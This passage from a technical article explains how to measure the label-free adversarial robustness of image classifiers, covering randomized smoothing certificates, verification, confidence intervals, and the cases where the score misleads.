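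Second, randomness makes the gradient noisy, so the attack may wander instead of moving steadily toward a different class. That makes the score too high. The two errors generally won't cancel. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding randomized models, along with models that have zero gradients or run an optimization each time they classify an image.

Croce and Hein tested some randomized models. They averaged the gradient over 20 passes at each step of the attack, then averaged the accuracy over five runs on the finished images. The result was lower than the published figure for all nine combinations of model and budget, and more than 10 points lower for seven. One model's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

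For relative robustness, the tester can handle the randomness as with language models, by comparing the most common class over, say, 100 runs of the unaltered image with the most common class over 100 fresh runs of the attacked one. Repeating the comparison without a perturbation shows how many changes are due to chance.

### Dummy classes

A recent type of defense gives the model twice as many outputs as there are classes. Each real class, such as "cat", has a matching dummy class. During training, the model learns to assign clean images of cats to "cat" and attacked ones to "dummy cat". When the model is in use, a final step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so an attack that moves an image from one to the other doesn't change the final prediction.

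A label-free test can give a score that is too low or too high here. If it compares the model's raw outputs, it counts a move from "cat" to "dummy cat" as a changed prediction, and the score is too low. If it compares the final answers but the attack only pushes the input out of "cat", the input gets stuck in "dummy cat" and the score is too high.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, measured the second error using true labels. With $K$ real classes, they number the dummy partner of class $y$ as $y+K$. An attack succeeds only if some other output beats both:

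$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})<\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i$$

Their attack lowers both logits at once, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one dummy-class model had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack. The new attack beat that result after three steps and reduced accuracy to 32.01% in 100, while a version with target classes reached 29.52% in 1,000. Two other models fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

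To use this attack without labels, the tester first converts the clean output to a real class, since the model may assign even an unaltered image to a dummy class. That real class then replaces $y$ in the condition above. Merging each pair of outputs by keeping the higher logit, and then running an ordinary attack, may not be enough. Switching abruptly between the two logits has much the same effect as merging them, and Yu and colleagues found that it made their attack weaker than gradual weighting did.

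## Stating the uncertainty of the score

A measured score can differ from the true relative robustness for two reasons. An attack can miss perturbations that would change a prediction, so the measured score is an upper limit on $S$ for the tested inputs. Those inputs are also a sample of the data the model will receive, and a sample's score can be too high or too low by chance. Testing more inputs reduces the sampling error but not the error from missed perturbations.

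### A range instead of a single number

Suppose the city tests its vehicle classifier on 2,000 unlabeled images from the new cameras. An attack changes 760 predictions. For 900 other images, a certificate proves that the prediction is stable.

| Result | Images | Share | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack changed the prediction | 760 | 38% | no |
| The image has a certificate | 900 | 45% | yes |
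| Neither | 340 | 17% | unknown |

On these images, $S$ is 45% if all 340 undecided images are unstable and 62% if all are stable. Without certificates, the tester could say only that $S$ is at most 62%.

Sampling error comes on top. For a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn inputs, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 2.2 points at the lower end and 2.1 at the upper end, so the range for all the images the cameras produce is 42.8% to 64.1%.

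The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack changed none of the 2,000 predictions, the formula would give a margin of zero, although the attack might still succeed on up to 0.15% of all images (with 95% confidence). The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this problem by using exact binomial probabilities.

The formula also assumes independent images, but video frames are not independent. If the 2,000 images were 50 nearly identical frames of each of 40 vehicles, the margin would be about 15 points. The tester should use one frame per vehicle or compute the interval by resampling whole vehicles.

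Two models can differ in robustness even when their intervals overlap. Suppose that under the same attack, 70 images are stable only for model A, 30 are stable only for model B, and the models agree on the other 1,900. Only the 100 images on which the models differ affect the comparison, so A's measured score is two points higher than B's, with a margin of about one point.

### Why certificates need no labels

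Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no test that satisfies

$$\mathrm{cert}(x)=1\ \Rightarrow\ h(x')=h(x)\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

The condition on the right is the one in the definition of $S$, and it doesn't include the correct class. The implication holds in only one direction, so an image without a certificate may still be stable.

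Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize how researchers present certificates. A certificate limits how close the nearest class-changing input can be, but it doesn't show that the original prediction is right. This is a serious objection to using certificates as evidence of security, but it doesn't affect relative robustness, because $S$ also counts inputs whose predictions are stable but wrong.

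Most papers report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that have both a certificate and a correct prediction. This is a valid lower limit on $S$, but it can be far below $S$. In one ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.06% of images had a certificate, while certified accuracy was 56.08%. The 14-point difference comes from images that had a certificate but a wrong prediction.

### Randomized smoothing

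Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for almost any classifier, but it does so by turning the classifier into a different one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a base classifier $f$ and define a smoothed model $g$, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\nu)=c\big],\qquad \nu\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

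Here $\nu$ is random noise added to every pixel value, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. A share $p$ of the standard normal distribution lies below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Testers usually assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which simplifies the radius to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

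The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation of length $d$ shifts the whole cloud. Of all the base classifiers that give the winning class a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, the one for which that share drops most has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. The share then drops to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $d<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

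Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that class.
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

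Suppose the city uses $\sigma=0.25$ and a budget of length 0.5, and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies of one image get the class "van". The lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.989, and the radius is $0.25\times2.29=0.57$. This exceeds the budget, so the image has a certificate. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Among 2,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most two, which would reduce the lower limit of 45% by at most 0.1 percentage points.

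If the procedure abstains, the image has no certificate. The deployed model can abstain too, because it also estimates the vote, usually from fewer copies. On ImageNet, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make the vote on a certified image so close that the model abstains, because the certificate guarantees only which class would win with unlimited copies. A tester who counts abstaining as a changed prediction therefore needs a stricter certificate that guarantees the winning class a clear lead.

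The certificate covers only $g$, so the attack must also target $g$, using the averaged gradients and fresh votes described earlier for models with random outputs. Attacking an ordinary network and certifying a smoothed one can put the lower limit above the upper limit. Cohen and colleagues found that their smoothed models had far higher certified accuracy than an undefended network of the same design had under attack. If the city deploys $f$, certificates for $g$ give no information about the deployed model's score.

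The attack and the certificate must also have the same budget. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a length of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a standard ImageNet image, so a certificate for length 0.5 covers only a small part of the changes such an attacker can make. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares an attack that limits the change to each feature with certificates that limit the total length of the change. It also measures robustness to the attack only on inputs the model gets right, but certified accuracy on all inputs. Robustness to the attack exceeds certified accuracy by up to 30 points, but the two figures aren't upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

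### Verifying the network itself

Other methods produce certificates for the original network. The simplest computes the range of values that each part of the network can take. The classifier in the four-pixel example answers "left" if the top-left pixel minus the top-right one is positive, and an attacker can change that difference by at most 0.063:

| Image | Difference | Range under attack | Certificate? |
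|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.737 to 0.863 | yes, for "left" |
| Fragile | 0.02 | −0.043 to 0.083 | no |
| Misread | −0.20 | −0.263 to −0.137 | yes, for "right" |

The misread image gets a certificate although "right" is the wrong answer.

In a deep network, such ranges quickly become too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts $a-a$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better verifiers track these relationships with linear bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound. An exact verifier continues until it finds either a proof or a perturbation that changes the prediction, so given enough time it can decide every image.

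A third approach is to build a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes. If a two-class network answers according to the sign of $f(x)$, and a perturbation of length $d$ changes $f(x)$ by at most $Kd$, then no perturbation shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can change the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies this principle to networks with up to two billion parameters. The certificates involve no random sampling and cover the network that makes the predictions.

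Verification software for standard tests takes the true class as input. If the model misclassifies an image, the software reports the clean image itself as a counterexample. A label-free test should instead supply the model's prediction on the clean image, as it does for the attack.

### What certificates can cover now

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include results from α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds and branch and bound. The table compares the reach of the three approaches.

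| Work | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | length 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 83.54% | 66.04% |
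| Ladner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Smoothing has improved greatly since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reached 37% at length 1.0. But Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have margins of error of about nine percentage points.

All these models were specially trained to make certificates easier to obtain, which can lower accuracy. The verified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.19%, compared with 93.68% for the current RobustBench leader. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing also works poorly on base classifiers trained without noisy images. For an ordinary accurate network, the tester may get hardly any certificates, and the range for $S$ will then start near zero.

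Exact verification can also run out of time. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 tasks across six networks and left 2,994 undecided. The undecided share was highest, at 14.33%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. That network's certified accuracy was 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%.

Verifiers can contain bugs. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN gave 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, with one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a prediction very close to a class boundary may change despite a proof. A tester should therefore attack the certified images too. If the attack changes a certified prediction, the certificate or the test is wrong.

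### Narrowing the range

In the city's test, the 340 undecided images account for 17 points of the range. Testing 8,000 images instead of 2,000 would halve the sampling margins to about one point but leave this 17-point gap about the same. A better use of extra computing time is to work on the undecided images. Stronger attacks, chosen with the checks for a weak attack described earlier, can lower the upper limit, and better certificates can raise the lower one.

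With smoothing, more noisy copies help most when an image is close to being certified. If 99% of copies agree and $\sigma$ is 0.25, 1,000 copies give a radius of 0.49 and 100,000 give 0.57, so only the larger run certifies the image at a budget of 0.5. The tester could start with 1,000 copies and use 100,000 only for images that fail. Each run would need a stricter confidence level, because the chances of a false certificate in the two runs add up.

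The time saved can be large. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 61 hours for 2,000 images. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) improves the mathematics instead, deriving tighter certificates by also accounting for how quickly the model's output can change near the image.

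Some faster methods give a weaker guarantee. The smoothing certificate of Zargarbashi and colleagues requires 1,950 model runs. They replace these with a single run of a faster test, which approved 56.11% of ImageNet images. Their guarantee limits how often, on average, the test approves a perturbed image whose prediction has changed. An approved clean image may still have a perturbation that changes the prediction, as long as the test rejects the perturbed version. The share of approved clean images is therefore not a lower bound on $S$.

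### A curve over several budgets

A score at one budget doesn't show how robust a classifier is at slightly larger or smaller ones. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting a robustness curve over all budgets. They compared small CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways to resist attacks. The table gives robust error, the share of images that a network misclassifies before or after a PGD attack.

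| Budget per pixel | Adversarial training | Robust loss (KW) | Margins and adversarial training (MMR + AT) | Margins for several budget types (MMR-UNIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Whoever chooses the budget could therefore make it look like the best or the worst of the four.

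These errors depend on labels, but rankings by relative robustness can change in the same way. In an example constructed by Risse and colleagues, two classifiers classify every clean input correctly, so robust error equals stability risk. At one budget, an attacker can change half of the first classifier's predictions and none of the second's. At twice that budget, the attacker can change all of the second's predictions but still only half of the first's.

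A curve can also show that a model fits the test too closely. In two of the networks that Risse and colleagues studied, robustness fell at a different rate once the budget exceeded the one used in training. Training may have moved the class boundaries just beyond that distance.

For relative robustness, the tester should plot two lines, an upper one from the attack and a lower one from the certificates. The true curve for the tested inputs lies between them. Smoothing gives a certified radius for each image, so one run gives the whole lower line. That line drops to zero at about $3.8\sigma$, the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies of an image can certify even if the model gives them all the same label.

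Each line must describe a single model. Cohen and colleagues list the best certified accuracy at each length, which comes from a smoothed model with $\sigma=0.25$ at length 0.5 and from another with $\sigma=0.5$ at length 1.0. The city can deploy only one of these models at a time.

### Random perturbations

Relative robustness is a worst-case score. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how often random perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. For an input $x$ and a random perturbation $\delta$, the label-free version is

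$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)=h(x)\big]$$

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same, but its formula compares the prediction with the true label. The two definitions agree only when the prediction on the clean input is correct.

If each pixel of the fragile image in the four-pixel example is changed by a random amount, drawn uniformly from −8/255 to 8/255, the prediction changes 23% of the time, so the image's probabilistic robustness is 77%. The clear and misread images each score 100%, so the average over the three images is 92%, while their relative robustness is 67%.

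Average probabilistic robustness is never below relative robustness if all the random perturbations are within the budget, since every stable input scores 100%. It is easy to estimate without an attack or a certificate, and the only error is from sampling. The result depends on the type of noise, so the tester has to state it. The measure suits questions such as how often sensor noise will change a prediction, but it is no substitute for $S$ when someone may choose the perturbation deliberately.

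Training a model to resist one kind of perturbation, random or adversarial, doesn't necessarily make it resist the other. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved robustness to both, whereas methods aimed at random perturbations did less to stop attacks.

The probability $p_A$ measures how consistently the base classifier $f$ gives one answer under random noise. The radius formula turns $p_A$ into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier $g$, but not for $f$.

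### What to report

Readers need the following details to interpret or repeat a measurement. The right-hand column gives possible entries for the city's test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | smoothed vehicle classifier, $\sigma=0.25$, 10,000 noisy copies per prediction |
| Inputs | 2,000 images, one per vehicle, drawn at random from one month of recordings, none excluded |
| What counts as a change | a different top class, not a switch to abstaining |
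| Budget | length 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Attack | PGD on the smoothed model, with the loss, step size, 100 steps, five random starts and software version |
| Certificates | randomized smoothing, 100,000 noisy copies, 99.9% confidence per image |
| Counts | 760 changed, 900 certified, 340 undecided |
| Range for $S$ on the sample | 45% to 62% |
| Range with sampling error | 42.8% to 64.1%, at 95% confidence |
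| Other budgets | upper and lower curves for lengths from 0 to 0.9 |
| Clean accuracy | unknown for these cameras |

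## Recognising when the score misleads

Relative robustness can be close to 100% for a useless classifier and far lower for a perfect one. A weak attack also inflates the score, but the failures below would occur even if the attack found every perturbation that changes a prediction. A tester can look for signs of most of them with few or no labels.

### Constant classifiers

A classifier that labels every image a car has a relative robustness of 100% at every budget. Real networks can come close to this if training goes wrong, or if new images are so dark that the network can barely distinguish them.

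The easiest check is to count the clean predictions in each class. If the city's classifier calls 97% of night-time vehicles cars, and traffic surveys put the share of cars at about 70%, the score isn't trustworthy until someone explains the difference. Another check is to measure the score at a large budget. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so the true score can't exceed the share of the most common predicted class. If the measured score is still near 100%, either the classifier predicts the same class for nearly every image or the attack is weak, and you can tell which from the class counts.

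Class counts can fail to show that a classifier ignores a rare class. If one vehicle in 10,000 is an ambulance, the counts will look normal even if the classifier never predicts "ambulance". The tester can check for this by running the classifier on a few pictures known to show ambulances.

A classifier can also spread its predictions evenly across classes and still be useless. Suppose one uses only average brightness, calling images above 0.5 vans and the rest trucks. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift the average by at most 0.031. If the images' averages are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the attacker can change the class of only about 10% of them, so the score is about 90%. Looking at a few dozen images from each predicted class would make the problem obvious, even though counting predictions wouldn't reveal it.

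### Rankings that reverse

Relative robustness can rank two models in the wrong order even if neither is close to constant. In this invented example, the better model has the lower score:

| Share of inputs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stably right ($R$) | 60% | 45% |
| Fragile right | 30% | 15% |
| Stably wrong ($W$) | 2% | 25% |
| Fragile wrong | 8% | 15% |
| Clean accuracy ($A$) | 90% | 60% |
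| Relative robustness ($S$) | 62% | 70% |

Model 1 is 30 points more accurate on clean inputs and 15 points more accurate under attack. Model 2 still scores eight points higher, because its stably wrong share is 23 points larger.

A tester who knows both models' clean accuracies can check whether the bounds on their robust accuracies overlap. Here, Model 1's robust accuracy is between 52% and 62%, and Model 2's is between 30% and 60%. These ranges overlap, so the tester can't tell from the scores which model is more robust.

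Without labels, the tester can compare the two models' predictions. If both predictions on an image are stable but they differ, at least one model is stably wrong, so

$$W_1+W_2\ \geq\ \Pr\big[\text{both predictions are stable and they differ}\big]$$

Suppose this happens on 20% of the images. The two models' stably wrong shares then add up to at least 20%, which is enough to account for an eight-point difference in score. A low figure is less informative, because both models may make the same stable mistakes.

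Tao and colleagues trained two networks on Tiny-ImageNet, one with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES, and both had a robust accuracy of 22.03%. Relative robustness could be as high as 50.08% for the first and 46.99% for the second, but any difference between the networks' scores would be misleading because it would come entirely from stably wrong images.

### Poorly trained models

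A related problem affects the ratio of accuracies that some papers call relative robustness. *LR0.FM* gives the example of ALBEF, a model that matches images to text, tested on aircraft photographs. Its accuracy was 2.7% at full resolution and 1%, the same as random guessing, when the photographs were shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The ratio is 37%, although the model could hardly recognize any aircraft even at full resolution.

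The benchmark's solution is to multiply the ratio by

$$1-e^{-200E^2}$$

where $E$ is the full-resolution accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. For ALBEF, $E$ is 0.017 and the factor is 0.056, so the score drops from 37% to about 2%. For a model 20 points better than chance, the factor is above 0.999 and the score hardly changes.

The ratio is high because low resolution rarely pushes accuracy far below chance. Relative robustness has no such floor, since a model that guesses badly can still change its guess. Low accuracy therefore doesn't produce a high score by itself, as Tao and colleagues' deliberately flawed networks show. The published accuracies under harmful and helpful perturbations give an upper limit on $S$ for each network. These are the limits for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

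| Training | Simple network (MLP) | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 43.20% | 59.70% |
| On random pixels instead of images | 13.96% | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| On randomly assigned labels | 0.00% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| On correct labels | 1.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The networks trained on random labels had about 10% accuracy, no better than chance, and an attacker could change almost all their predictions. An attacker could also change almost all the predictions of the WideResNet trained on correct labels, which had a clean accuracy of 95.41%. A score near zero therefore doesn't distinguish an accurate but fragile model from a useless one.

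The untrained WideResNet was no more accurate than the ones trained on random labels, but its score could be as high as 59.70%. This figure is an upper bound, so the true score may be lower. Tao and colleagues suggest that the larger networks' random starting weights were poorly scaled, which could make the networks' output less sensitive to changes in the image.

A tester can measure this effect by running the same attack on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores 50% and the trained model scores 55%, much of the trained model's score may come from the network's insensitive design rather than its training.

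### Changes that correct an error

The score can also understate robustness, because it counts every changed prediction as a failure, including a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 84.08% and a robust accuracy of 51.98%, so an attacker could make 32.10% of all predictions wrong. Helpful perturbations could correct another 12.84%, about four-fifths of the network's errors. Those predictions are unstable too, so the stability risk is between 44.94% and 48.02%. Reading it as the harm an attacker can add would overestimate that harm by 13 to 16 points.

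Unstable errors can be useful. Suppose a system classifies several slightly altered copies of each image and sends the image to a person if the answers differ. This safeguard can catch unstable errors but not stable ones, yet a model with stable errors gets the higher score.

One label-free check is to run a slower but more accurate model on the clean images. If the two models' clean predictions differ on many of the images where the attack changed the tested model's prediction, the tested model was probably already wrong on many of them before the attack.

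### Changes in the correct answer

When truth proximity fails, the score can penalise a classifier for following a real change in the correct answer and fail to penalise one that misses the change.

The random bit strings of Diochnos and colleagues make the first error easy to calculate. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when ten particular bits all equal 1, and a classifier has learned exactly this rule. It is never wrong, on any string. But if an attacker may flip up to $r$ bits, with $r$ at least 1, the prediction-change risk is

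$$2^{-|h|}\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{|h|}{i}$$

where $|h|$ is the number of bits in the learned rule, here ten. The sum counts the settings of those bits with at most $r$ zeros, which the attacker can turn into a "yes", plus the single setting with no zeros, which one flip turns into a "no". With three flips the risk is 17%, and with five it is 62%. The perfect classifier's relative robustness is therefore 83% or 38%, although every one of its changed predictions is correct.

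The opposite error appeared when Diochnos and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on strings of 100 bits. FIND-S starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a bit whenever it finds a "yes" example in which that bit is 0. If the true rule has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is a "yes". FIND-S trained on 7,232 random strings and almost never saw one, so it kept all 100 bits and answered "no" to practically everything. The other method, the swapping algorithm, allows at most eight bits in its rule. These are the approximate results for a true rule of 20 bits:

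| Algorithm | Bits in the learned rule | Average flips to change the prediction | Average flips to cause an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND-S | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Swapping algorithm | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The FIND-S rule looks more than twelve times as robust as the other rule when judged by changed predictions, but it is only about two and a half times as robust when judged by actual errors. Both rules are right on more than 99% of random strings, so clean accuracy wouldn't explain the difference.

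The same thing happens with images if the budget is large enough. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct answer changes but the model's prediction doesn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such examples from MNIST's handwritten digits. Their program looked for the most similar digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the changes. They also made some by hand. An example counted as successful if more than 70% of human labelers agreed on a new label.

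| Largest change to any pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model certified at a perturbation budget of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, a proof guaranteed that the model would give the original label under any permitted perturbation, so its relative robustness was at least 87%. But its labels matched people's on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones.

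If the handmade examples are typical, a classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its prediction on 88% of images at this budget, so its relative robustness would be at most 12%. The score ranks these two models in the wrong order. Standard robust accuracy does too, because it compares every prediction with the original label.

Choosing a smaller budget helps but isn't enough, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its meaning. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird recognizable. They prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgment is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A model may therefore need to resist some large changes and respond to some smaller ones. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training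 Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time made models better at responding to changes in meaning while preserving their resistance to ordinary attacks.

This is a much smaller concern for photographs at 8/255. The MNIST budget of 0.4 is 102/255, almost 13 times as large, and the pineapple needed far bigger changes to individual pixels than 8/255 allows. For an unfamiliar kind of image or a larger budget, the tester can ask someone to try to change what a few dozen images show by editing them within the budget. If this often works, a high score at that budget is a bad sign. At 0.4, an automated search succeeded less than half as often as people did, so it is a poor substitute.

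### Images with no clear answer

Some images have no clear correct answer even before anyone alters them. If a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog and the model changes its answer from one to the other, the change counts fully against it, although neither answer is clearly wrong.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured how common such images are in CIFAR-10, using a dataset in which several people had labeled each of the 10,000 test images. Let $\eta_y$ be the share of people who chose class $y$, and $c$ the official label. The label uncertainty of an image is

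$$1-\eta_c+\max_{y\neq c}\eta_y$$

If 60% of people say "cat", which is the official label, and 30% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.7. A value of 0 means everyone agrees with the official label, 1 means another class is as popular as the official label, and 2 means everyone agrees on a different label.

More than 80% of the images had an uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% were above 0.7. Models were more likely to misclassify unclear images. The images that leading robust models got wrong had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

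However, the effect on robustness scores was small. When Zhang and Evans left out the most uncertain 2% of images, one model's robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. Leaving out 2% of images would change a relative robustness of 60% by little more than a percentage point at most. Ambiguity therefore explains little of a low score on CIFAR-10.

Dark or blurred images from the city's cameras could be much less clear. The tester can show several people a sample of the images whose predictions changed and count how often these people disagree about the clean version. Software that uses a model's own probabilities to find doubtful labels may not be a good replacement for this check. Zhang and Evans tried one such method, and it often picked different images from those that people found doubtful.

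### A control for random noise

A prediction on unfamiliar data may be so close to a class boundary that random noise changes it. It still correctly counts as unstable, but the result then gives little information about deliberate attacks.

In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attacked face-recognition models using photographs of people who were not in the models' training data. These photographs had no correct class, so the researchers needed a substitute label that would survive random noise. They used the unordered set of the model's three most likely classes, and counted a change only if the new top three had no class in common with the old. For example, if a model trained to recognise ten people gave its top three classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for a stranger's photograph, all three would have to be replaced for the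 change to count.

This rule tolerates small changes in order, but it can never give a lower score than the usual rule, because the top class must change if every class in the group does. It also needs enough classes. With four classes, any two groups of three overlap, so every classifier would score 100%.

A tester who keeps the usual rule can run a control instead. The procedure is to add random noise within the budget to each image, repeat this a fixed number of times, and record whether the prediction ever changes. The city's results might look like this:

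| Images | Changed by random noise | Changed by noise or attack | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 1% | 38% | 62% |
| Night | 31% | 45% | 55% |

The day and night scores are only seven points apart, but almost every change during the day requires a deliberate attack, while random noise is enough to cause more than two-thirds of the changes at night. The classifier may therefore be unreliable at night even if nobody attacks it.

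As with rewordings, the share of changed predictions rises with the number of noisy copies, so the tester should state that number. The tester should not subtract the noise result from the attack result, because the attacker can use the noise perturbations too. If noise changes a prediction that the attack did not change, the attack missed a perturbation it should have found.

### Training a model to raise the score

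Relative robustness becomes much less trustworthy when a model is trained to improve it, because the easiest way to make predictions consistent is to make them constant. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues trained a CLIP encoder only for stable embeddings, and it became useless as a classifier.

Bianchettin and colleagues compared two less extreme ways to train on unlabeled images. Both start with a copy of an accurate but fragile network, called the student, and use the original network as a teacher. Let $f$ and $g$ be the class probabilities that the student and teacher give. The self-consistency method minimizes

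$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

and the teacher-anchored method minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(g(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

In each formula, the first term keeps the student close to the teacher on clean images, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, applies to attacked images. The formulas differ only in whether the second term pushes the student's output on an attacked image towards the student's own clean output or the teacher's.

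Suppose a student gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image. If the teacher puts almost all its probability on one class, the first term is about 2.3. Under self-consistency, the second term is zero, so the total loss stays at about 2.3 however large $\beta$ is. With the teacher as the anchor, the second term is also about 2.3, so the total loss rises with $\beta$ and reaches about 30 at $\beta=12$.

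Bianchettin and colleagues attribute the difference to what each training step can change. Under self-consistency, the student can reduce the loss by moving its attacked output toward its clean one or its clean output toward its attacked one. The second option damages clean predictions and is a particular risk early in training, when attacks still change the student's output greatly. The teacher doesn't train on attacked images, so its outputs are a steadier target, though they aren't completely fixed because some of its layers adjust to each batch of new images.

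The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured with 20 steps of PGD. The distorted images have added noise, blur and color changes.

| Unlabeled training images | $\beta$ | Self-consistency: clean | Self-consistency: robust | Teacher: clean | Teacher: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, undistorted | 6 | 79.06% | 45.50% | 88.22% | 46.39% |
| 50,000, undistorted | 12 | 66.65% | 39.32% | 87.89% | 47.47% |
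| 50,000, distorted | 6 | 56.64% | 26.74% | 64.19% | 33.18% |
| 50,000, distorted | 12 | 46.70% | 23.28% | 63.16% | 34.18% |
| 5,000, undistorted | 12 | 47.72% | 16.10% | 74.20% | 32.24% |
| 5,000, distorted | 12 | 26.30% | 4.50% | 43.58% | 20.30% |

On undistorted images, doubling $\beta$ slightly raised the share of the self-consistent student's correct predictions that survived the attack, from 57.6% to 59.0%. But it also cut clean accuracy by 12 points, so fewer predictions were correct to begin with, and robust accuracy fell by six points. For the teacher-anchored student at $\beta=12$, only 54.0% of correct predictions survived, yet its robust accuracy was eight points higher.

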